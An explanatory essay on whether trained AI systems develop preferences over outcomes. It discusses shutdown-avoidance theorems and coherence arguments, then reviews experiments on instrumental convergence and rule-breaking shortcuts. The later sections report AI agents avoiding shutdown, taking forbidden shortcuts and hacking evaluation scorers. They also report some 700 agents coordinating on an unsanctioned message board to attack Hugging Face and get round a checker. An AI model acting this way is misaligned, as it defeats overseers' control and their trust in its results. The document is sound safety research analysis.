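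A goal can also be written as a target distribution g over observations, meaning a set of probabilities for what the agent is to observe. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares this view with the utility view and translates a target into a utility with the formula u = Σₜ ln g(xₜ), where xₜ is the observation at step t. If a heating system's target is a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, its utility at each step is minus half the squared distance from 20, plus a constant. The formula translates only the goal, because the two views also differ in how the agent chooses its policy.

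The list of variables is harder to settle. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. Broome's justifiers were meant to resolve the same difficulty for outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

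This is only a limited challenge to the measures, because Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A low score may mean only that someone left out the variable the agent cares about. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) raises the more awkward possibility that an agent's way of dividing the world into states develops together with its goal. An observer who fixes the list of variables in advance may then be using distinctions that the agent doesn't make.

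One could look inside the system instead. In the discussion under Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody has explained what it means, beyond behaviour, for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. He compared utility to health points in a computer game. Health points are related to health, but a doctor who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn little about livers.

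Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical that examining a system's internals can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems can implement one goal in many ways, but results from two artificial tasks are weak evidence about what a better method could find in a larger network.

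They also point out that a goal may not lie wholly inside the system. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may be looking only for something yellow. As long as the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, both descriptions of its goal are short and predict every turn. To find out which is right, an observer has to put something else yellow in the maze.

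## Whether training produces preferences over outcomes or over actions

The people who train an AI system choose what to reward, but two systems that want different things can earn exactly the same reward throughout training. In the same way, a mouse may learn to look for yellow things because every yellow thing in its mazes has been cheese. Whether training favours utility functions over outcomes or over action histories therefore depends on what is rewarded and on how far the reward determines the system's preferences.

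### What each training signal scores

Large language models first learn to predict human writing. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word the human author wrote. When the model later writes text, each word is an action, so this training scores single actions by whether they match a person's, whatever happens afterwards.

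In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their abilities from learning to predict text. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model will correctly answer a difficult proof question: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after learning to predict text, 1 per cent after training on human preferences, and 30 per cent after training on automatically checked tasks. He credits the first stage with 99 per cent of the improvement, but by his figures it accounts for 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95 per cent, which supports his claim almost as well. He allows that this could change if developers rely much more on automatically checked tasks.

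In training on human preferences, people compare transcripts and a second model learns to predict their choices, much as Leike and colleagues proposed. This model supplies the reward. Because the reward depends on the whole text, two conversations that end the same way can get different scores, but nothing outside the text can affect it. If the agent explains how to repair a boiler, the rater judges how good the explanation looks, and the state of the boiler does not change the reward.

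With automatically checked tasks, a program runs the agent's code against a set of tests or compares its final answer with the correct one. The reward depends only on the result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. Byrnes describes this training as selecting for competence by any means that work. The result the program checks may also differ from the one the developers intended. He mentions a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game indefinitely, and early training environments with bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating.

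A person or another model can also mark each step of a solution. Shah's rationalising function is an extreme case of this step-by-step supervision, because it does not depend on the result at all. A human marker's judgements usually depend partly on the result she expects. For example, a maths teacher who ticks a line of working usually thinks it helps towards the answer.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a related method in 2025 called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, but MONA credits it only with the reward for its own step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

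Suppose the agent should end with a 1 on the screen, but pressing 0 at step 2 secretly breaks the checking program, which then awards 2 points for any screen instead of 1 point for the correct one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits pressing 0 with the 2 points, so the agent learns to press 0. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no point in pressing 0 might score it at 0.2 and pressing 1 at 0.8, so the agent learns to press 1. If she mistakenly approves of pressing 0, the agent will still learn to break the checker, but only because of her approval, not the later points.

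| Training signal | What earns the reward | Best sequences in the screen example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Each action that matches a person's | Whatever the person pressed |
| Human preference | A transcript that raters like | ON-1-1, if raters find it tidier than ON-0-1 |
| Automatic check | A final screen that shows 1 | ON-0-1 and ON-1-1 |
| Step-by-step supervision | Each press that the marker approves | ON-1-1, if she ticks every 1 |
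| MONA | Each press that the overseer expects to help | ON-0-1 and ON-1-1, if she thinks step 2 is irrelevant |

Only the automatic check is purely outcome-based. The other four score actions, although people's expectations about results affect three of them.

### Why the reward leaves the preference open

It would be natural to infer that checked tasks produce agents that care about results and that step-by-step marks produce agents that care about steps. The inference fails because the reward acts on the agent from outside. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training changes the adjustable numbers in the agent's network, w, by

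Δw = η · R · ∇ ln π(a | h).

Here π(a | h) is the agent's probability of taking action a after history h, R is the reward it then received, and η sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to w makes the action more likely. A high reward therefore strengthens whatever in the network produced the action. The formula doesn't require the network to represent R or aim at it. Turner made a similar argument in 2022 that reward is not what a trained agent optimises, and the same warning applies to all the signals in the table.

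Suppose an automatic check gives 1 point whenever the screen ends on 1. One agent wants a 1 on the screen, and another has a habit of pressing ON, 1 and 1. Both get the same reward on every run, so training strengthens the habit as much as the goal. If the developers swap the two digit keys on half of the runs, the agent with the habit gets the point only half the time, while the agent that wants a 1 gets it every time if it can see which key is which. The check is unchanged, so the difference in reward comes from varying the training runs.

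Training that scores actions can also produce preferences over outcomes. Byrnes points out that a model trained to write what people write also picks up human-like desires and beliefs, because these underlie the writing. A model trained to predict each move a chess player makes may come to play as if it wanted to win.

The training data leave most of an action-history utility function undetermined, even if the agent never meets a new situation. If ON-1-1 is the only sequence the agent ever produces in training, a utility function that explains this must rank it first among the eight sequences, but the other seven can come in any of 5,040 orders. If the agent can later meet situations that training never included, the function must also assign values to the histories that follow them, and the training data do not constrain those values.

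Some of the preferences consistent with a model's behaviour in training are worrying. Ngo and colleagues argue that an agent with a misaligned goal would behave as people wish as long as it expects to be penalised otherwise. It would then earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goal that led it to seek that reward. Byrnes similarly argues that human-preference training cannot distinguish a model that stays nice from one that is nice until it sees an opportunity to act otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of a model's tendencies are of the first kind, 5 per cent are of the second, and 35 per cent are rude or incoherent. If training removes only the third group, the first two grow to 92 and 8 per cent, but their ratio is still 12 to 1. Byrnes expects training on tasks whose results are checked to shift the ratio towards the second kind.

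### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what we can predict about an agent when all we know of its goal is that it fits the training data. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function over states. Their training-compatible goal set contains every such function for which the trained agent's action was the best available in every state it visited during training, and they assume that the goal learned in training is a random draw from this set.

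They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end both belong to the set. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent that reaches a state it never visited in training. One action there shuts it down, and the others lead to states that are also new. The agent can't reach any training state from there. The rewards of the new states therefore had no effect on training, and we can swap them without leaving the training-compatible set. This lets Krakovna and Kramar apply the retargeting theorem of Turner and Tadepalli.

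The swaps involve states that the agent can reach and then revisit for certain. For such a state, let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted:

V = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · (1 if the agent is in the state at step t, and 0 otherwise)].

The shutdown state gives its reward only once, while repeatedly revisiting another state gives V times that state's reward r. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must therefore be at least Vr. If the two rewards are swapped and V is greater than 1, revisiting gives V times the old shutdown reward and shutting down gives only r, so the agent does better by staying on. With n states for which V exceeds 1, each swap produces a different goal, so at least n/(n + 1) of the variants favour avoiding shutdown, apart from ties. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit, so n eventually includes every state the agent can keep revisiting.

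We can try this on the endless screen, where OFF blanks the screen for good and ON lights an empty screen for one step, after which the agent can hold either digit forever. For each digit, V is γ/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 whenever γ is above 1/2. The theorem then guarantees that at least two thirds of the variants favour ON. At γ = 0.9, V is 9. If we draw every reward uniformly between 0 and 1, OFF is best only if

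blank > lit empty screen + 9 · better digit,

which happens with probability 1/972, or about 0.1 per cent. With the same discount factor, the earlier calculation gave 35 per cent, because the blank screen then paid its reward at every step.

Krakovna and Kramar's prediction also depends on their assumption that no reward is negative. If we draw the rewards between −1 and 0 instead, OFF is best with probability 0.96, because shutting down gives a negative reward once and staying on gives negative rewards forever. Subtracting 1 from every reward would make no difference if all runs had the same length, but here the lengths differ, so it reverses the prediction.

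They suggest that future work relax the other assumptions, which are finitely many states and actions, a high discount factor, no overlap between the new states and the training states, a learned goal, and a random choice among compatible goals. Thorstad examines the result along with other power-seeking theorems and doubts that permuted variants are informative about any actual agent.

### A dispute about the random choice of goal

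When Krakovna presented the result online, Turner criticised the assumption that the learned reward function is chosen at random from the training-compatible set. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese that is always near the top-right corner of its maze. The set includes a reward function that agrees with the cheese reward in every training maze but, in every other maze, gives 1 for standing on the bottom-left square. Very few functions in the set would make the mouse look for cheese in a new maze, or even go to the top right. Under this assumption, the behaviour Turner had observed in a maze-solving network would therefore be very unlikely. He had correctly predicted that behaviour by supposing that the network would be drawn to things that had often accompanied its reward.

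Krakovna agreed that the set of goals cannot predict how an agent will behave in general, but replied that one may still be able to predict that it will avoid shutdown, since this holds for most goals in the set. She also thought that an agent drawn to cheese and corners would have some reason to preserve itself, although she had no precise argument for this. Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. He still thought power-seeking reasonably likely, but not because of these assumptions.

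Another participant defended the theorem by arguing that the network need not contain anything resembling a reward function. A policy can be optimal for a reward function that appears nowhere inside it, just as momentum is conserved even if somebody sticks a label with the wrong momentum on a moving object. This makes the assumption much easier to satisfy, but it weakens the prediction because, as Turner pointed out, almost any generalisation fits some reward function. The theorem is useful only if the agent's choices in new states resemble those that are optimal for a typical reward function in the set.

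### Adding preferences over actions to the set

Krakovna and Kramar consider only rewards on states. If a reward may also depend on the latest action, we can include that action in the description of the state. There are still finitely many states and the agent can still revisit them, so their proof still applies without changes.

If utility can depend on the whole action-observation history, the state has to include that history. No state can then recur, because a history only gets longer. V is never greater than 1, so n is 0 and the guaranteed share, n/(n + 1), is also 0.

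The conclusion may still be true even though the proof fails. Suppose the agent meets the three-step screen example, and we draw a random utility for each complete history. Training included none of these histories, so every such utility function is compatible with it. As in the case without training, the probability that OFF is best then depends on whether the agent's record continues after shutdown.

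| Compatible goals | What happens after OFF | Probability that OFF is best |
|---|---|---|
| Endless screen, state rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9 | Blank pays once | 0.1% |
| The same | Blank pays at every step | 35% |
| Endless screen, state rewards from −1 to 0, γ = 0.9 | Blank pays once | 96% |
| Three steps, one utility for each complete history | The record ends | 20% |
| The same | Useless key presses enter the record | 50% |

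The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore remains when action-history utilities are included, provided that shutdown stops the agent from acting, although this needs a different proof. The tendency disappears if the agent keeps pressing keys after shutdown and its utility may depend on which keys it presses.

A training-compatible set may also contain both outcome-based and action-history utilities. The probability of OFF then depends on the share of each kind, as with the mixture of goals considered earlier. We can't determine these shares with Krakovna and Kramar's method, because both kinds fit the training data equally well. We need some reason to think that training produces one kind more often than the other.

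### Coherence as a pressure on the agent

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but objects that Shah's argument concerns logical possibility, when what matters is which behaviour is likely. Pressure towards coherence could make some kinds of agent much more common without ruling any out.

She also distinguishes an agent whose behaviour an observer can describe as coherent from one that is coherent by its own preferences. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from outside, but we expect only the second couple to settle their conflict and drive off.

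Her example of a machine is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes the upgrade was for. An observer could say that the assistant wanted this exact sequence, or liked agreeing to things. But if it instead prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change its policy, because the policy spends the user's money for nothing.

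Grace sees three ways such reasons could shape AI systems. An agent may repair its own preferences, its makers or its training may favour coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete others. She mainly discusses the first.

She then argues that an agent that becomes more coherent usually becomes more goal-directed. If an agent is indifferent to trading a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, she expects it to settle on a fixed price, such as 12. She thinks it is much less likely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or a ride on a dolphin. A fixed price also wastes less than a shifting one, just as a car makes more progress with one driver than with two who keep taking the wheel from each other to go to different places.

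Pressure towards coherence is plausible for an agent whose preferences already concern things like money and balls. Grace adds that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still violate independence in Allais's gambles, despite hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. An agent with nothing like preferences may face no such pressure, although its makers may still want to change it. Grace also doubts that a truly incoherent agent must want to become coherent by its own standards.

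Ngo's complaint that nobody has explained coherence except in terms of behaviour came in a comment under Grace's essay. Her argument needs preferences that are separate from behaviour, and she comes closest to defining them in a footnote, where she suggests that something inside an agent may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this still defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's argument applies again. He sympathised, because he thinks cognitive science is not yet advanced enough to define them in any other way. He argued that until someone can say what makes a real agent coherent, we can't say that real agents have reason to become coherent.

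The example of the parked cars is the best answer to him, because we can know that two people disagree without watching the car. Researchers might one day find similar conflicts inside a network. The footnote has another problem. If preferences must favour certain *outcomes*, the agents under the pressure already care about outcomes. In the discussion, Grace suggested distinguishing between the step from no goals to weak goals and the step from weak goals to strong ones. Her argument supports only the second step. Shah thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cared about anything.

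### Yudkowsky's reply to Shah

In 2026, Yudkowsky objected that Shah's essay misses how the argument works in practice. A trader with circular preferences among three fruits, who will pay a penny for each exchange, loses three cents each time round the circle. Shah argues that the trader may simply want to have traded in a circle. Yudkowsky answered that almost any training that grades later results will eliminate such a preference. He made the same claim about evolution, and used it to explain why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

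Suppose 99 per cent of a population of trading programs trade round the circle once per round, turning a dollar into 97 cents, while the others keep their dollar. If each round copies the programs in proportion to the money they have left, the circular traders fall below 1 per cent after 302 rounds. Because the copying depends on money, they decline even though their trades perfectly maximise a utility function over histories.

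Training is even less likely to preserve arbitrary preferences over actions. Suppose that each of k training tasks assigns the digits to the two keys at random, and an agent is rewarded only if the screen ends on 1. Half of the agents want the screen to end on 1, and the other half prefer an arbitrary key in each task. Each agent in the second group has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of succeeding on every task. If training keeps only the agents that always succeed, the outcome-directed agents make up 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵏ) of those that remain, or 99.9 per cent after ten tasks.

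*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky cited the hack, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

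A participant in the discussion replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that the arguer must supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will display instrumental convergence. Shah argues that the conclusion needs both parts. An agent that wants to act at random and without any foresight may do so with perfect competence and never seek power.

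On this view, Yudkowsky's comment gives a good reason for the first part. Developers already train systems on results, especially with automatically checked tasks. The participant thought that future powerful systems will very probably care almost entirely about outcomes, but insisted that no theorem guarantees this. Anyone trying to build a safe system should therefore examine this premise, which the participant thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume without argument.

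Another participant objected to using "coherence arguments" only for the second part. They said that people use the phrase for a wide family of arguments, many of which do imply goal-directed behaviour, including Yudkowsky's argument about training. They thought anyone who wants to reserve the phrase for the theorems should propose another name for the family. If the phrase is used in the broader sense, the title of Shah's essay is misleading because it seems to dismiss the whole family. The first participant replied that a prediction about how developers will train AI is a different kind of claim from a theorem about what competent agents do. Both sides accept that training can give a system goals, so they disagree mainly about what the phrase should mean.

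They also disagreed about how much selection can achieve when agents care about something other than the score. The first participant imagined a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care about finishing with the most play money and only want the share prices to show their favourite numbers. There would then be easy profits that nobody took. The reply was that such pupils would soon run out of money and consistent traders would dominate the market. That holds only if some pupils want the money and if losing it stops the others from trading.

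In a separate discussion, a participant suggested that preferences over outcomes have an advantage even without further training, because an agent passes them on to its successors more easily. An AI that wants more people to live has a reason to build successors that want the same. An AI that objects only to committing murder personally need not give that objection to the systems it builds. Another participant was less sure, because people can feel responsible for what they build. Someone who builds a robot to kill a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot did the killing. An aversion that covers such cases could also pass to successors.

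Selection by results also removes only preferences that reduce reward. A program that trades in circles only when exchanges are free loses nothing, so it remains as common as before. An agent that wants the digit 1 but would never cut the wire to its off-switch scores the same as one that would, whenever the wire is out of reach. If cutting the wire would raise the score on some tasks, training on results selects against the refusal to cut it. If the developers deduct points for cutting it, training favours agents that leave the wire alone, including those that do so only to avoid losing points.

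## What experiments on trained models show about their preferences

Experimenters can test whether a trained model has preferences about outcomes by changing what an action achieves and checking whether the model still takes it. Some recent experiments do this, while others record only a model's answers about what it would do or prefer.

### How answers change during training

Byrnes expects training on automatically checked tasks to favour models that are nice only until they see an opportunity to act otherwise. If he is right, and such models value survival and resources as means to other goals, signs of this should become more common as that training continues.

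Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such signs in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. The model learned first from example responses, then from pairs of responses labelled better and worse, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark introduced by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025. The tasks describe situations in which an AI could, for example, evade shutdown, copy itself, deceive people or pretend to be aligned. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

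| Copy of the model | Instrumental responses (of 76) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38% |
| Checked results, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| Checked results, step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| Final model | 9 | 12% |

Between the first copy and the last, instrumental responses disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. In a larger model of the same family, the number of tasks with instrumental responses fell from 27 to 17. Taken at face value, these results count against the prediction.

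The rise and fall may appear only in GPT-4o's scores, however. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, and it agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 69 per cent of them, which they call moderate. But the share on which the two agreed is identical to the share that GPT-4o scored as *not* instrumental at the start (75 per cent), at step 800 (78 per cent) and at the end (88 per cent), and it stays close to that share in between. We would see this pattern if Gemini scored almost no responses as instrumental, in which case its scores would show neither a rise nor a fall. The average gap between the two judges' scores also suggests this, because it equals GPT-4o's own average score at the start and at the end.

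Some prompts also invite the behaviour they test for. One tells the model it is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asks it to include any steps that people might not notice. A model that follows instructions closely will describe such steps. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a copy that had learned to reason at greater length might not have reached its answer.

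Even with a perfect judge, the experiment could not isolate the effect of checked results, because all 16 copies come from one sequence of training and no copy continued with preference training for the same length of time. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a program that checks a maths answer also gives the model little direct reason to gather resources or preserve itself. They warn that the fall could mean that the model reasons less about such strategies, or only that it expresses that reasoning less often.

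A model's answers to a questionnaire also do not demonstrate that it has a particular motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human preferences. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper warns that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive to survive.

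### Changing whether a shortcut helps

Schlatter and colleagues gave models tools and a real opportunity to interfere with a shutdown mechanism, and found that some models did so while trying to finish a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected that conflicting or ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the empirical argument needs substantially more evidence before it can support the claim that shutting down AI systems will be catastrophically difficult.

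One response to this objection is to compare several decisions by the same model. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies between such decisions. A test of this kind might ask a model whether better software should replace it, then swap the roles, keep the facts the same, and ask whether the model should replace worse software. A model whose only preference was for the best software would answer yes both times.

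In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the situation more systematically. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model can reduce the services and request more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program then checks the state of the files, so no judge has to interpret what the model wrote.

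Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for 210 runs per version and 1,680 in total. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, about 5 per cent.

| Version | Official route | Shortcut | Runs in which models took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Open | Forbidden | 4 |
| With monitoring | Open | Forbidden | 6 |
| Vague rules | Open | Unclear | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Open | Forbidden | 4 |
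| Critical stakes, existential framing | Open | Forbidden | 3 |
| Permission | Open | Permitted | 17 |
| Permission, but no use | Open | Permitted, useless | 1 |
| Blocked route | Blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

The two versions that permit the shortcut give the most direct evidence on whether models choose actions for their results. They differ only in whether the shortcut helps complete the task, and models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it did not. A model with a fixed habit of using any permitted shortcut would have taken it equally often in both.

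The low numbers in the first five rows are weaker evidence about whether the models respect rules, because a model that cares only about finishing the task doesn't need the shortcut when the official route is open. For the same reason, raising the stakes might make no difference while that route is open, and no version combined higher stakes with a blocked route.

When the official route is blocked, a preference for finishing the task conflicts with a preference for keeping the rules. Models broke the rules in 37 of 210 runs. Faced with a 500-credit shortfall, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5's behaviour fits a utility function that values finishing the task but assigns negative utility to breaking the rule. A model that could not work out how to use the shortcut would also leave the task unfinished, so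 the other 173 runs may not all show restraint.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the three tasks with the most cases on the Gemini models, with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, a statement of the rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report the problem each reduced the number to 4 of 18. A reminder does not change what the shortcut achieves, so a model that cared only about finishing the task should have ignored the reminder unless it expected a penalty.

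The experiment has no condition in which the official route is blocked and the shortcut is useless, which would help to distinguish a preference for results from a habit. A model that has learned to try the next tool it can find whenever an official one fails would take a working shortcut when the official route is blocked, and so would a model that wants the task finished. If the shortcut were useless, the first model would still try it, but a model that knew this and wanted only the result would have no reason to.

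Even that test would not rule out other explanations, because whatever the model would do in new situations, some utility function over action histories fits both that behaviour and the recorded runs. A short rule such as "finish the task unless a clear policy forbids the means" is more plausible than most of these functions, but the recorded behaviour does not exclude them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their benchmark records what models do, not their underlying goals.

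### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

Another approach is to ask models which outcomes they prefer and look for a utility function that fits the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which state it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B.

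A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they treated each outcome's utility as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

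The triviality objection does not apply here, because this formula cannot fit every possible set of answers. The parrot counts as the same outcome whatever the alternative is, so we cannot explain circular choices by splitting one outcome into two, as we did with the banana. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which gives 2 to the power 124,750 possible patterns of choice if we ignore ties. Only about 2 to the power 3,767 of these match a ranking of the outcomes. Random answers would be circular in a quarter of all triples, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1 per cent in the largest models.

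The fitted utility functions had higher test accuracy for larger models, meaning that they more often predicted the model's choice between two outcomes. They also agreed better with larger models' choices between gambles, with the utility of a gamble coming closer to the expected utility of its possible results.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value a starting state according to the end states it is likely to lead to. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting states and two end states, with fixed probabilities of getting from each start to each end. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a start that leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models' values reflected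 which end states usually follow from which starting states.

The hardest test used open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. A random choice among ten paintings would do so 10 per cent of the time, so the utilities predict the answers much better than chance, but they still get a substantial minority wrong.

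Nevertheless, the method can hardly detect preferences about actions. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers to remove the effect of order. A model that always answers A would therefore appear to choose each outcome half the time. A constant utility function would fit these results, so the model would seem indifferent, although it follows a strict rule about which letter to write. Combining the orders makes sense for learning how a model ranks outcomes, but it removes the kind of preference that a utility function over action histories would represent.

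The questions also concern only states of the world. One could test whether a model cares how a result comes about by having it choose between getting the same result after telling a lie and getting it after telling the truth. Consistently choosing the truthful version would be evidence that the model has preferences about its own actions.

A more basic difficulty is that choosing A affects only the text and does not give the model a parrot. A model that had learned how people typically answer such questions could have a consistent ranking without trying to bring anything about. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings are more alike, and suspect overlapping training text is the cause. They also trained simple classifiers to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and these were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the network contains information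 about the ranking, but not that this information governs what the model does when it has tools.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more strongly disfavoured outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, while the moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change with size. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This resembles Gallow's result that random desires often favour their own preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

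### Whether models try as hard as they can

A model may state a goal or receive one in its instructions and still put little effort into achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

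A model that does its best gets 1, even if its best is poor, and random behaviour gets 0.

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, and used the result to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow 16 cm and it achieves 15.7 cm, its score is (15.7 − 15) / (16 − 15), or 0.7.

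"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be.

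The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped a little but did not close the gap. These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they often invented the environment's replies.

A low score does not show that a model lacks preferences over results. Everitt and colleagues measured only progress towards the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that cared about both the height of the tower and the length of its output might sensibly stop after one measurement. Its utility would depend partly on its own actions (how much it writes) and partly on the tower's height. But a model that had merely learned to produce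 short answers would behave the same way.

Poor ability can also look like lack of effort, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests an agent's basic abilities before changing its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, which suggests that it had not simply memorised a route. But irrelevant features that resembled a goal still influenced it. An observer who saw only the original environment could not have distinguished the goal from these features. The study also looks for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity, which might help when several goals predict the same behaviour.

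### What the Hugging Face agents were pursuing

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents and much longer runs than any of these experiments. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated it from outside the company, about 1,200 agents communicated on the unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

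They conclude that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding the program that scored the test, not at stealing answers. The agents were looking for a general way to pass tasks they could not complete. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The two statements are compatible if the agents were pursuing a passing score when their task was to solve a security problem by a particular method.

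Much of the evidence fits a preference for results. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. Similarly, the models in *Instrumental Choices* broke rules most often when the official route was blocked. Agents on the board tried several approaches to the same goal and shared what they learned. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted a passing score could have predicted this general pattern, but not each step.

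The agents thought that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they spent days trying to get round this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented the check. The agents' effort makes sense only if we attribute a false belief to them as well as a goal.

It is less clear whose success the agents were pursuing. To get information for the others, some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. This rules out the simplest version of the results reading, in which each agent cares only about its own score. Agents that recruited others for these experiments often looked for ones with little budget left. Those agents had less to lose, so even slight concern for the others might have been enough to make them take part.

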